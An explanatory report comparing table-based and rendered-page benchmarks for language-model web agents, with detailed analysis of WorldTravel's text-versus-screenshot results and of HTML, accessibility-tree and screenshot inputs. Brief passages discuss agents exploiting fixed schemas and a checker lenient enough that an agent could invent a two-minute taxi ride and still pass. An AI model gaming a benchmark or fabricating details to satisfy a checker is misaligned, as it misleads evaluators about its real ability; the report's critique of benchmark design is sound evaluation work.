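# Web-navigation benchmarks for language-model agents: why rendered pages instead of structured databases

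## Facts in a database record and facts on a webpage

A web-navigation benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring method used to measure how well an AI system does things on websites, such as finding a product, booking a ticket, or changing a setting in a shop's back office. The system being tested is an agent, which here means a language model (a program that produces text in response to text and, in newer versions, images) running in a loop. The agent receives an observation, chooses an action, receives the result, and continues until it gives an answer or runs out of steps.

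Some agent benchmarks use no websites. Instead, the agent queries a database and gets a structured record back. These benchmarks and web benchmarks often depend on the same facts. For example, a designer can put the fact that a museum has a ticket left for 10:30 in a table or on a booking page. The table is easier to build, keep unchanged and score, so the case for pages depends on whether page-based tasks measure something that table-based tasks don't.

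### The agent loop

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines a compact notation for the loop. An environment has states S, actions A, observations O, and a transition function T: S × A → S, which gives the state that follows each action. At step t, the agent picks an action aₜ based on the user's request, the current observation oₜ, and its earlier actions and observations. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives oₜ₊₁. At the end, a reward function scores the whole run on whether the agent did what the user asked.

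A shopping site's state includes every order in its database, but the agent sees only the page it has open. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes web tasks as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state.

In this notation, the museum's state is the same whether the agent reads a record or a page, since the 10:30 slot is gone in both cases. The two cases differ in O, the form in which the agent sees this state, and A, the actions it can take to see more.

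### One sold-out slot, two interfaces

Take a user who wants to visit a museum on 14 August at 10:30, when that slot has sold out.

Programs usually get such facts from each other through an API, or application programming interface, which is a set of functions that one program offers to another. A language model cannot run a function itself. It writes out the function's name and arguments as text (a tool call), the software around the model runs the function, and the result becomes the next observation. If the museum offers a function for ticket slots, the agent supplies the museum's name and the date, and might get this back:

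```
{"museum": "City Museum", "date": "2026-08-14",
 "slots": [{"time": "10:00", "available": true},
           {"time": "10:30", "available": false}]}
```

The format is JSON, plain text in which every value has a label. The agent has to choose the right function, fill in two arguments and read one field. Museum, date, time and status arrive together, and the label "available" identifies what the value means. A structured interface is any channel that returns facts as labelled fields like this, such as an API, a database query or a table.

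Now suppose the museum has only a booking page. The agent gets a rendered page, which is the page as a browser displays it after running its code and drawing its layout. The browser also keeps the Document Object Model, or DOM, a tree of all the elements on the page, such as headings, pictures, menus and buttons. One button in that tree has the text "10:30". On the screen it is grey while the buttons next to it are black, and the word "unavailable" may not appear anywhere.

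To get the same fact, the agent has to:

- reach the booking page, perhaps from a search engine or the museum's front page;
- bring up 14 August in a calendar that opens on some other date;
- notice that the button is grey, and work out that grey means sold out and not just unselected;
- tie the button to the right museum and the right day, since the button itself carries only a time;
- remember the result after moving on to the next page.

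The calendar step also requires grounding, which means matching an intended action ("pick the 14th") to the right element or coordinates on the page. An agent can choose the right date and still click the wrong square.

Some of these failures give no sign that anything is wrong. A database query with a malformed date usually returns an error or no results, but a web calendar still showing July when the agent needs another month displays a plausible list of slots. The agent may then plan the rest of the day around them.

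### TravelPlanner, a benchmark made of tables

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a typical table-based benchmark. It has 1,225 trip-planning requests. In one, five people with pets want to spend a week in three Colorado cities, starting from Indianapolis, with entire rooms, four kinds of cuisine and a budget of $15,100.

The agent has six search functions over nearly four million records, of which about 3.8 million are flights. The flight function takes a departure city, a destination and a date, and returns departure and arrival times, distance and price. The accommodation function takes a city and returns room type, price, minimum stay, maximum occupancy and house rules. The model is prompted to alternate between a thought, an action and an observation, and to save useful results in a notebook, because the planning step uses only the notebook's contents. Agents therefore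 have to keep track of earlier results when they search a database, as they do when they browse webpages. A script then checks the finished plan against eight commonsense rules, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice, and against the user's requirements. A plan passes only if it meets all of them.

The database never changes, so every agent works with the same data, but some of that data is invented. Xie and colleagues computed each flight's price by multiplying its distance by a random factor between 0.2 and 0.5. They also assigned restaurants to cities at random, so the database lists a restaurant named Bombay Vada Pav in Charlotte. They altered the data partly so that models could not answer from memory. An advantage of tables is that a designer can rewrite a column in an afternoon.

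In 2024, GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of the benchmark's 1,000 test requests, and the other models passed none. Xie and colleagues also ran an easier version that gave the model all the necessary information at the start, so it didn't have to search. GPT-4-Turbo then passed 4.4%. Fetching clean records was therefore a real obstacle for that model, and agents sometimes kept retrying a wrong date even though the search returned nothing. But most of the difficulty was in the planning, since 95% of plans still failed when the model had all the facts.

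Scores on TravelPlanner have since risen a great deal. GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of the 180 validation requests. *TriFlow* (2025) reports a 91.1% pass rate on the same requests, using GPT-4o in a multi-agent system that retrieves information, plans, and then repairs its plan up to eight times. Trip planning in general is still unsolved. On *TREK* (2026), a newer benchmark, GPT-5.6 produces a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks. Its plans contain no invented facts on 94.9% of tasks but meet all of the traveller's needs on only 50.7%. Getting facts wrong is therefore no longer the main way the best models fail on such a test, and a designer who wants to test whether an agent can find the facts at all needs to make them harder to get.

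### From toy pages to working websites

Page-based benchmarks are older than the language models now most often tested on them. In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues wanted a more realistic training ground than video games for reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward). Crowdworkers wrote questions and showed how to answer them on real websites with keyboard and mouse. The researchers stored the network traffic so that agents could practise on an offline approximation of each site. The same line of work produced MiniWoB, a collection of very small artificial pages, each with one short task. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018) introduced an extended version, MiniWoB++, with longer tasks, looser wording and randomly varied layouts.

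*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tests agents on shopping rather than on clicking the right box on a toy page. It simulates a shop with 1.18 million products taken from Amazon and includes 12,087 written instructions. An agent searches, opens products, picks a size or colour and buys. The best model succeeded 29% of the time, against 59% for human experts. But the humans used the ordinary webpage, while the models read a simplified text version and chose among text buttons. The comparison probably overstates the models' relative ability, since the clutter had already been removed from their pages.

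In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) went back to real sites, with 2,350 tasks on 137 of them. Their pages had 1,135 elements on average, compared with 38 in WebShop and 28 in MiniWoB++. They recorded the pages while people carried out the tasks, then asked a model to predict each next step by choosing an element and whether to click it, type in it or select from it. On new tasks from sites like those in its training data, one fine-tuned model got 52.0% of steps right but only 5.2% of tasks, because a single wrong step fails the task. An agent also can't take a different but valid route if nobody saved the pages along it.

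WebArena removed that limit. Zhou and colleagues installed working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store's management system, filled them with real data, and wrote 812 tasks. The benchmark is self-hosted, meaning that testers install the sites themselves and can reset them. An agent may take any route, because tasks are scored by their outcome, such as whether an order now exists. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for humans.

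An agent can do many of those tasks without seeing the page by working from the accessibility tree, which browsers build from the DOM for screen readers. The tree is shorter than the DOM and lists elements with their roles and labels. Koh and colleagues therefore wrote 910 tasks that depend on what things look like, such as adding "something like what the man is wearing" to a wish list. The best agent had a success rate of 16.4%, compared with 88.7% for humans.

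Those gaps have narrowed quickly. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) report that multi-agent systems score above 70% on WebArena's public leaderboards and single frontier models above 50%. They measured 49.0% for Gemini 3 Pro on a 449-task portion of VisualWebArena. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the current successor. It has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, and 79 of the tasks need information from audio or video. Two coding agents, Codex running GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, share its best result at 62.3%.

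### Three demands in one phrase

Requiring an agent to use a rendered page can mean at least three things. The agent may have to read pixels, for example to tell a grey button from a black one. It may have to find the page by searching and following links. It may also have to act on the page by clicking, typing and scrolling. Benchmarks often separate these skills, sometimes unintentionally, although they feel like one skill to a person booking a ticket, who uses them all at once.

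*WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a trip-planning benchmark. In its page-based setting, the agent calls a function with an attraction and a date and gets back a screenshot of the booking page, already set to that date. The agent has to spot the greyed-out slots, but it never clicks anything. The browsing agent for *WebMall* (2025), a benchmark of four simulated shops, is a nearly opposite case. According to *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), that agent searches each shop, follows links, clicks and fills in forms, but it reads each page as HTML, the page's text code.

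| Benchmark | Must read pixels | Must find the page | Must click and type |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | no | no | no |
| WorldTravel, screenshot setting | yes | no, a function call returns it | no |
| WebMall, browsing agent | no, it reads HTML | yes, across four shops | yes |
| WebArena | no, though screenshots are an option | yes | yes |
| VisualWebArena | yes | yes | yes |

The screenshot setting of WorldTravel and the WebMall browsing agent both count as page-based, but they share none of the three demands, so a model could be excellent at one and hopeless at the other. If scores fall when a designer replaces records with pages, the drop is hard to interpret until one knows which of the three demands the pages added.

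Researchers classify WebArena's input inconsistently. Wang and colleagues' table lists it among the benchmarks whose input is screenshots, while Kerboua and colleagues' table marks it as having no vision component. Each description has some basis, since WebArena offers screenshots but its tasks do not require them. Still, a reader who saw only one of the tables would misunderstand what a WebArena score measures.

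### Why designers choose pages

The most common reason for using rendered pages is coverage. Deng and colleagues wanted an agent that could work on any website, unlike agents that depend on a pre-defined API for each service. Someone has to write and maintain each API, and a small museum that sells tickets online may never do so, even though it has a webpage. Koh and colleagues add that people design webpages for human viewers, so icons and colours often convey information that the text leaves out.

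This argument applies to the web as it stands, which could change. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets services offer functions directly to language-model agents. If most shops and museums adopted something like it, an agent that could not read a booking page would lose much less. But it would still not get data in one uniform format. In the WebMall comparison, *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* gives each shop its own functions behind MCP, and the JSON they return differs from shop to shop.

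Another reason is that someone has already selected and organised the facts in a table. Before adding the field "available: false", somebody has to decide that availability matters, name it and attach it to the right museum, date and time. Wang and colleagues object that earlier travel benchmarks supply constraints already normalised, whereas a real traveller has to piece them together from booking portals, guides and menus. This seems right about what tables leave out. Their own pages are less realistic than the argument suggests, since language models wrote them as static HTML and people then reviewed them. The recorded sites in Mind2Web, with roughly a thousand elements per page, are closer to what an agent would meet outside a test.

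Wang and colleagues also worry that agents can exploit a fixed schema, a set of fields that never changes. If availability is always in the same field, an agent can learn to look there and score well without learning anything useful outside the benchmark. They give this as a reason for their design, not as a behaviour they observed. The worry is plausible, but it applies to pages as well, since an agent could exploit a booking page that always shows sold-out slots in the same grey boxes. They evidently saw this, because they varied the look and structure of their pages to stop agents from fitting to a template. Kerboua and colleagues go further and include two file-storage applications that do much the same job with different folder models, permissions and DOM structures. In both cases the protection comes from the variety, and a table-based benchmark could get some of it by renaming and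 rearranging its fields between tasks.

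## WorldTravel: the same trips planned from text and from screenshots

The cleanest way to measure what pages add to a test is a matched comparison, which keeps the tasks and grading the same and changes only the agent's interface. *WorldTravel*, published in February 2026 by ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, includes one. The agent plans the same trips twice, and the same functions return text in one run and screenshots of webpages in the other. Neither run involves searching or clicking, so a difference between the two scores should mostly reflect how well the model reads screenshots.

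### Tasks, pages and functions

The benchmark has 150 tasks, 30 each in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. Each task describes some travellers and what they want to see and eat, and the agent has to return a timed schedule with costs. It chooses from 36 attractions, 25 restaurants and 26 hotels, which together have 2,003 webpages. Most of these are booking pages, one for each of the 61 attractions and restaurants on each of the 31 days in August, which makes 1,891. The other 112 are guides, menus, lists and transport tables.

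The agent reaches the pages through eight functions and may make at most 30 calls:

- three list the attractions, restaurants and hotels in a city;
- two show the booking page of an attraction or a restaurant on a given date;
- two show the guide to an attraction or a restaurant, with recommended lengths of stay and, for restaurants, the menu;
- one shows a city's transport table, with the time and cost of getting from each place to every other.

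The facts about a single visit are therefore on different pages. The transport table alone is a lot to read as an image. For Berlin, it covers several ways of travelling between 17 places, which make 136 pairs.

The standing instructions given before each task include a warning that grey time options are unavailable, so the model only has to see that a button is grey, without working out what grey means.

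For the most tightly constrained tasks, Wang and colleagues wrote a valid itinerary first, then blocked time slots and changed ticket numbers on the pages until no other itinerary worked. A program can therefore grade an answer by checking for one known entry time. The team also made further tasks from core scenarios by varying the travellers' ages, budgets or ticket types, so the 150 tasks are not all separate problems. A second annotator solved every task independently, and an outside reviewer checked it again.

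### What makes a schedule feasible

Activity i starts at time sᵢ and finishes at time fᵢ. The hard constraints all concern time, and a schedule that breaks any of them is infeasible.

| Hard constraint | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entry slot | sᵢ ∈ Rᵢ | The visit starts at one of the free slots, Rᵢ |
| Opening window | [sᵢ, fᵢ] ⊆ Wᵢ | The whole visit falls within the permitted hours, Wᵢ |
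| Minimum stay | fᵢ − sᵢ ≥ pᵢ | The visit lasts at least pᵢ minutes |
| Travel and buffer | sⱼ ≥ fᵢ + τᵢⱼ + δⱼ | The next activity, j, starts only after the journey (τᵢⱼ) and the time needed for queues or security (δⱼ) |

The soft constraints concern money and preferences. The agent has to give the correct cost for each visit or meal, Cᵢ(y) = Cᵢ*, where y is the itinerary, and choose the hotel that fits the travellers' wishes. Each task has between 10 and 23 constraints, of which 6 to 13 are hard. TravelPlanner averages about three, by Wang and colleagues' count.

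The last formula in the table uses the end of one visit to limit the start of the next, so a mistake early in the day can invalidate later parts of the plan.

### One day in Berlin, worked by hand

In one WorldTravel task, for example, two parents and their adult children want to spend 5 August at the DDR Museum, the Berlin Story Bunker and the cathedral, with lunch at Zur and dinner at Rutz. The reference solution has entry slots at 10:00, 14:00 and 18:30. The minimum stays are 120, 240 and 120 minutes, with 60 minutes for lunch and 120 for dinner. The family must arrive at each attraction 15 minutes early.

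Assume, to make the sums easy, that every journey takes 15 minutes and that the restaurants have tables at 12:30 and 21:00. The day then looks like this:

| Activity | Start | Finish | Arrival at next place | Latest permitted arrival there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR Museum | 10:00 | 12:00 | 12:15 | 12:30 |
| Lunch | 12:30 | 13:30 | 13:45 | 13:45 |
| Story Bunker | 14:00 | 18:00 | 18:15 | 18:15 |
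| Cathedral | 18:30 | 20:30 | 20:45 | 21:00 |
| Dinner | 21:00 | 23:00 | | |

It works, but with no minutes to spare before the bunker or the cathedral.

If the agent mistakes the available 10:00 slot for a sold-out one, it might book 11:00, which is also available. The family then leaves the museum at 13:00, has lunch from 13:15 to 14:15 and reaches the bunker at 14:30, but they needed to be there by 13:45. Moving lunch doesn't help, because the bunker and the cathedral fill the rest of the day until 20:30. This one misreading leaves the agent without a feasible plan for the day, even if it reads every other page correctly.

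The opposite mistake is harder to spot. Suppose 9:30 is greyed out and the agent books it anyway. The family then has an extra half hour before lunch, and every later step works. The schedule looks more comfortable than the correct one, but nobody can carry it out because the 9:30 slot isn't free.

### Three scores

The main score is the feasibility rate, |F| / N, where N is the number of tasks and F is the set of tasks on which the agent met every hard constraint. The 9:30 schedule counts as a failure.

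The constraint violation rate gives partial credit. It is

1 − (1/N) Σ (n_H / |C_H|),

where n_H is the number of hard constraints met on a task and |C_H| is the number the task has. The Berlin task has 12, so the 9:30 schedule, with one of them broken, has a violation rate of 1/12, or 8.3%.

The third score, optimality given feasibility, is the average share of soft constraints met:

(1/|F|) Σ (n_S / |C_S|), summed over the tasks in F.

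This measure needs to be read carefully because it covers only the tasks that a model got right. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 60% on it from screenshots, but that is an average of only two schedules.

The program that checks the schedules may be more lenient than the formulas. Wang and colleagues describe three checks on hard constraints: whether the stay is long enough, whether entry falls at the right time, and whether the stated arrival is early enough. None of them uses the journey time. If the description is complete, an agent could invent a two-minute taxi ride across Berlin and still pass, as long as its other times were right.

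### Every model did worse from screenshots

Wang and colleagues tested ten models on text and seven of those also on screenshots. The table lists those seven, with task counts calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Feasible, text | Feasible, screenshots | Hard constraints broken, text | Hard constraints broken, screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.67% (49) | 19.33% (29) | 21.92% | 33.18% |
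| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.33% (32) | 14.00% (21) | 25.76% | 30.86% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.67% (25) | 2.67% (4) | 32.85% | 47.98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.67% (22) | 8.00% (12) | 32.87% | 40.10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.00% (15) | 2.67% (4) | 34.43% | 44.51% |
| Doubao 1.8 Pro | 8.67% (13) | 4.00% (6) | 37.79% | 46.63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.00% (12) | 1.33% (2) | 41.14% | 52.71% |

The tasks are hard for people too. Five people with graduate-level education tried a sample of 30 tasks. They produced feasible schedules 77.86% of the time and broke 6.48% of the hard constraints.

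Together, the seven models produced 168 feasible schedules from text and 78 from screenshots. Each model's drop is harder to interpret, because the tasks are so difficult that some models' scores were already low with text. Doubao 1.8 Pro's share of feasible schedules fell by only 4.67 percentage points, but it had solved just 13 tasks from text. Its violation rate rose by almost nine points, which is a better sign of how much the screenshots hurt its performance.

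### How much of the gap could be chance

GPT-5.2's score dropped 13.34 points, from 49 tasks to 29. A simple 95% interval calculated for this report, treating the two runs as separate samples, is about 3.5 to 23 points, so a drop is likely but could be small or very large. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a range from a 1-point gain to a 16-point loss, so that result on its own could be noise.

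These intervals are rough. Both runs used the same tasks, so comparing the runs task by task would probably narrow the intervals. But many tasks are variants of a shared scenario, so the 150 tasks provide less independent evidence than 150 unrelated tasks would, and the true uncertainty may be wider.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence of the gap. Wang and colleagues reran four models on all 150 tasks and told them to ignore prices and hotel preferences and consider only time.

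| Model, hard constraints only | Text | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.33% | 21.33% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.00% | 8.67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.33% | 6.00% |
| Doubao 1.8 Pro | 18.00% | 10.00% |

The gap reappeared for all four, at between 8 and 12 points. It would be odd for chance to produce that twice.

This rerun tested whether the soft constraints distract models from the hard ones, and Wang and colleagues conclude that they have limited impact. That fits GPT-5.2, which gained one task from text and three from screenshots, but not Doubao 1.8 Pro, which went from 13 tasks to 27 on text. Having to add up ticket prices seems to make weaker models much worse at planning the timetable.

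Wang and colleagues also claim that reading screenshots is largely independent of reasoning over text. They point out that GPT-5.2 lost 13 points while Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 7, but that six-point difference has an uncertainty of about 13 points either way, so it supports the claim very little. GPT-5.1 is a stronger case. It solved only seven fewer tasks than Claude Opus 4.5 from text, but it solved 4 from screenshots, compared with 21 for Claude Opus 4.5. Even this doesn't isolate the ability to read screenshots, since GPT-5.1 rose from 4 to 13 tasks on the same screenshots once it could ignore prices and hotels.

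### Slots, stays and early arrivals

Wang and colleagues also counted the tasks on which each model met all the constraints of one type. Averaged over the seven models, the rates were:

| Type | Text | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum stay | 42% | 30% |
| Entry slots and opening hours | 27% | 16% |
| Early arrival | 40% | 35% |

Time slots were the hardest to get right in both settings. In one failure, the model scheduled an exhibition tour for the morning when it ran only at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00. Slot errors accounted for nearly all of GPT-5.2's infeasible schedules. From text, it got every slot right on 51 tasks and produced 49 feasible schedules, compared with 32 and 29 from screenshots.

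GPT-5.1 got all the slots right on 53 tasks from text, slightly more than GPT-5.2, but produced only about half as many feasible schedules. The big difference was in early arrival, where GPT-5.2 succeeded on 75% of tasks and GPT-5.1 on 38%. Much of GPT-5.2's lead may therefore come from scheduling arrivals 15 minutes early, which most people wouldn't consider advanced planning.

A guide may recommend one minimum stay for a quick visit and another for a thorough one, so the agent has to decide which the travellers want. In the Berlin task, the family needs four hours in the bunker because the children are interested in German history. An agent that allows two hours may have read the guide correctly but misjudged how thorough a visit the family wants.

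Models produced feasible plans much less often when tasks had more hard constraints. On text, the average feasibility rate across models was 36.3% for tasks with six or seven hard constraints, 18.3% for those with eight or nine, and 3.4% for those with ten or eleven. It stayed about as low beyond that. GPT-5.2 declined the latest, staying above 40% up to nine constraints and falling to 13.5% at ten or eleven.

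Some decline is inevitable because every extra constraint is another chance to fail, but this decline is steeper than that alone would produce. If each constraint had the same, independent chance of being met, a feasibility rate of 36.3% at six or seven constraints would put that chance at roughly 86%. Tasks with ten or eleven constraints would then still be feasible about 19% of the time.

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to a capacity limit at about ten constraints. Their data fit that explanation, but tasks with many constraints can also share a core scenario, so a few scenarios that almost no model could solve would produce the same drop. Telling the two explanations apart would require adding constraints to a single scenario one at a time.

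### Planning or reading?

The most informative experiment is an ablation, a test that removes one source of difficulty to see what remains. Wang and colleagues took the 30 tasks they describe as the most tightly coupled, each with five fixed entry times, and put all the hard-constraint parameters into the prompt in structured form: free slots, opening hours, minimum stays, journey times and arrival buffers. The agent no longer had to fetch or extract anything.

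The help made almost no difference. GPT-5.2 solved 11 of the 30 tasks (36.67%) with or without it. GPT-5.1 went from four tasks to five, Gemini 3 Pro went from five to six, and DeepSeek v3.2 stayed at three, but Doubao 1.8 Pro fell from four to one.

The ablation doesn't by itself show that planning is a bigger problem than reading, because its baseline appears to be the text setting. It includes DeepSeek v3.2, which Wang and colleagues tested only on text. So the experiment compares facts that the agent fetches as text with facts that it gets as text at the start. It shows that fetching wasn't what held the models back, but not how much a model working from screenshots would gain from getting the facts at the start.

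In the main results, GPT-5.2 failed 121 tasks when planning from screenshots and 101 when planning from text, so about five-sixths of the failures remained without screenshots. The ablation makes it unlikely that fetching the text explains many of these. The remaining problems are mostly with scheduling, along with misjudged stays and forgotten buffers. Screenshots still made the task harder, reducing the number of successful schedules by about two-fifths. Someone who saw only the 19.33% success rate from screenshots would probably attribute far too many of the failures to misreading the images.

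The ablation has other weaknesses. Each of its 30 tasks is worth 3.3 points, and a simple 95% interval around 36.67% runs from about 19% to 54%, so the ablation could easily miss a moderate benefit. It also changed the prompt along with the information. The agent was instructed to ignore costs and hotels, but still had to infer whether the travellers wanted a brief visit or a thorough one.

The choice of tasks for the ablation is also puzzling. The printed prompt covers only Berlin, which has exactly 30 tasks, the same number as the ablation, so the result may apply to only one city. GPT-5.2 also did slightly better on these tasks, which were supposed to be the hardest, than on the full set (32.67%). Either the number of fixed entry times is not what makes a task hard, or these 30 are easier in some other respect.

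### What the screenshots leave out

Wang and colleagues call the difference between their two settings the "Perception-Action Gap". The name is too broad, because the agent takes no action on any page. The pages are also static, so a calendar can't open on the wrong month and a slot can't sell out while the agent is thinking. A model that had to find and operate the pages would have more ways to fail, and the 13-point difference doesn't include those failures.

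The two settings may also differ in more than format. Some Rome tasks involve booking pages that use colour to show which languages are available at which times. To turn such a page into text, somebody has to put the meaning of the colours into words. The text agent is given that interpretation, while the screenshot agent has to interpret the colours itself as well as recognise the characters.

GPT-5.2 generated the pages and also has the top score in both settings. Pages in a model's own style might be easier for it to read. GPT-5.2 still lost more points from text to screenshots than five of the other six models, but it kept a larger share of its text score than any model except Claude Opus 4.5, so some advantage is possible. Generating the same pages with a different model would settle the question. Wang and colleagues also used Doubao 1.8 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the pilot runs that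 filtered the tasks, which could have affected those two models' scores.

### Newer models

The only later scores on the same scale seem to be ByteDance's own. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) adds four models, and all of them did worse from screenshots:

| Model | Text | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Lite | 24.0% | 14.0% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 23.3% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.3% | 2.7% |
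| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 7.3% |

This now holds for all eleven models, though none of the new ones beat GPT-5.2. Seed2.0 Lite leads the larger Pro model by only one task from text and three from screenshots, so the difference means little.

ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports much higher scores for the company's Seed1.8 model, 52.1% from text and 47.2% from screenshots. The same model appears in Wang and colleagues' results as Doubao 1.8 Pro, with 8.67% and 4.00%. The model card reports the best of five attempts, so its scores are not comparable with the feasibility rates above.

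The two Seed2.0 models date from February 2026. ByteDance released their successor, *Seed2.1*, in June with a results table that compared it with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on many benchmarks, but not on WorldTravel. The published WorldTravel scores therefore cover only models from early 2026 and before, and the gap between text and screenshots may have changed since.

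## How a page becomes input for the model

WorldTravel compares a plain screenshot with text prepared in advance. Most web benchmarks take their text from the page itself in one of several ways, and the choice can change a score a great deal. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini the same 2,910 tasks in different formats, and within a single test setup its success rate ranged from 48.9% to 83.1%.

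### From page code to observation

A website sends the browser HTML, which lists the page's elements, CSS, which sets their colours, sizes and positions, and JavaScript, which can change the page after it loads. An agent's observation comes out of these in five steps:

1. The browser builds the DOM from the HTML and runs the JavaScript. On a booking page, the JavaScript might fetch the slots for 14 August and add a button for each one.
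2. The browser applies the CSS, works out where everything goes and draws the visible part of the page.
3. It also builds the accessibility tree, where an element can have a state, such as "checked", as well as its role and label.
4. The harness, which is the software connecting the model to the browser, copies one or more of these versions of the page into the model's input.
5. The model writes an action, such as `click('42')`, and the harness carries it out in the browser.

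The designer decides in step 4 what the model gets. Take a made-up version of the museum's booking widget, in which the 10:30 slot has sold out. As HTML, it might look like this:

```
<div class="slots">
  <h3 bid="38">14 August</h3>
  <div class="row">
    <button bid="41" class="slot">10:00</button>
    <button bid="42" class="slot s2">10:30</button>
  </div>
</div>
```

The harness has added the `bid` numbers so that the model can name an element. The accessibility tree for the same widget would be roughly:

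```
[38] heading '14 August'
[41] button '10:00'
[42] button '10:30'
```

A plain screenshot shows two buttons under a date, one with black text and one with grey. A marked screenshot adds a box around each button to the same picture, with a number, 41 or 42, beside it.

The formats also differ in cost, which depends on the number of tokens, the small units of text or image data that a model processes. The token counts below come from GPT-5.1's runs in an experiment in *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026). The figure for screenshots is the increase from adding one to the tree.

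| Input | How the sold-out slot appears | How the model points to it | Tokens per step | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | a button with the class `s2` | element ID | 56,653 | colour, if the CSS is elsewhere; anything on a canvas |
| Accessibility tree | an ordinary button | element ID | 6,720 | colour; most of the layout; anything on a canvas |
| Plain screenshot | a grey button | coordinates | about 700 | anything off screen |
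| Marked screenshot | a grey button numbered 42 | mark number | about 700, plus any text list of the marks | anything off screen; marks for elements that the marking script misses |

### HTML

The only sign in the HTML that 10:30 has sold out is the class `s2`, a label that ties the button to a CSS rule. That rule, something like `.s2 { color: #aaa; }`, is often in a separate file. Without it, the model cannot determine that `s2` means grey, let alone sold out. If the developer had named the class `sold-out`, the model could have identified the sold-out time from the HTML without the button's colour.

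HTML can also include content that a person can't see. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents reading the page's structure may get this hidden or off-screen content. One of the paper's test pages has a button that appears only when the mouse is over a panel, but an agent that reads the code could find the button without moving the mouse there.

A canvas causes the opposite problem. It is a blank rectangle that JavaScript draws on, and the HTML contains only the rectangle. If the museum drew its calendar this way, the page would look normal on screen, but its HTML would have no slot buttons.

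The biggest drawback of HTML is its length. At the average length in the table, an attempt that used all 15 permitted steps would take about 850,000 tokens, compared with about 100,000 for the tree. Few of a page's elements matter to any one task. Pages in Mind2Web have more than a thousand elements on average, but *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) reports a median of six actions on a page during a task.

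### The accessibility tree

The tree is much easier to read, but it doesn't show that 10:30 has sold out, because it describes what a screen reader needs to announce, which doesn't include text colour. If the developer had marked the button as disabled in the HTML, the tree would include that state and the agent could read it. Whether a tree-based agent can solve the task therefore depends on how carefully the museum's developer wrote the HTML.

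The tree also loses layout. Kwon and Lee describe how BrowserGym, a widely used harness, gets the tree from Chrome, removes elements with no accessible content and writes one line for each of the rest. It also removes wrappers that have no properties of their own, so separate groups can merge into one flat list. This isn't a problem in the museum widget, but on a page with slots for three museums, the agent could get a long list of times with no clear way to tell which museum each belongs to. Kwon and Lee changed the procedure to keep a wrapper when at least two of its branches have visible content. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes a related problem in which spatial relationships get lost because the tree's hierarchy doesn't match the visual layout.

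Region4Web uses the tree to divide a page into regions by purpose, such as a search form or a product card. Kwon and Lee acknowledge that the tree gives it less information on pages that use a canvas or whose code doesn't identify what elements are for. For example, a developer can make a block of text look and behave like a button, but the tree may list it only as text.

Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, tried to identify the details agents need. They took successful runs on WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, and had the agents report which parts of the HTML each action relied on. They then deleted those parts and let the agent continue. If the task failed twice, they looked for a minimal set of details whose removal still caused an error. In 80% of the 59 resulting cases, the set contained a single detail.

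Visible text was among the critical details in 18 of the 59 cases, and a field's current value in 13. Ten cases involved an `id`, the developer's internal name for an element, and six involved a class. Accessibility trees normally leave out both. These cases show that agents with HTML sometimes rely on labels that visitors to the site don't see. They don't establish that using only the tree would have caused a failure, because the agent might have found another way to do the task.

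### Screenshots, with and without numbers

A screenshot shows the grey button, and it would also show a calendar drawn on a canvas. But it shows only the part of the page visible in the browser window. If the 10:30 button is further down, the agent has to scroll and take another screenshot, whereas the HTML or the tree may already include it.

The model also has to give the coordinates of its target, as in `click(412, 305)`. A script can remove this need by numbering every element it identifies as clickable, so that the model can give the number instead. Koh and colleagues adapted this technique, called Set-of-Marks, for web pages in VisualWebArena because many models at the time had not been trained specifically to point to exact positions.

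The marks add clutter, and a script that looks for clickable elements can't label individual slots on a canvas. Some harnesses also supply the tree, but its contents may not match the screenshot. The agent's instructions in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) include a warning that some element IDs may not be in the screenshot.

VisualWebArena's 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much a designer can change a model's score by adding text. GPT-4 completed 7.25% of the tasks from the tree alone. When a separate model captioned every picture and the harness added the captions to the tree, GPT-4's score rose to 12.75%. GPT-4V, a version that accepts images, scored 15.05% with the tree, captions and a screenshot, and 16.37% with marks in place of the tree. The gain from marks is about 12 tasks out of 910, which could easily be chance.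 None of the other three multimodal models improved noticeably with marks.

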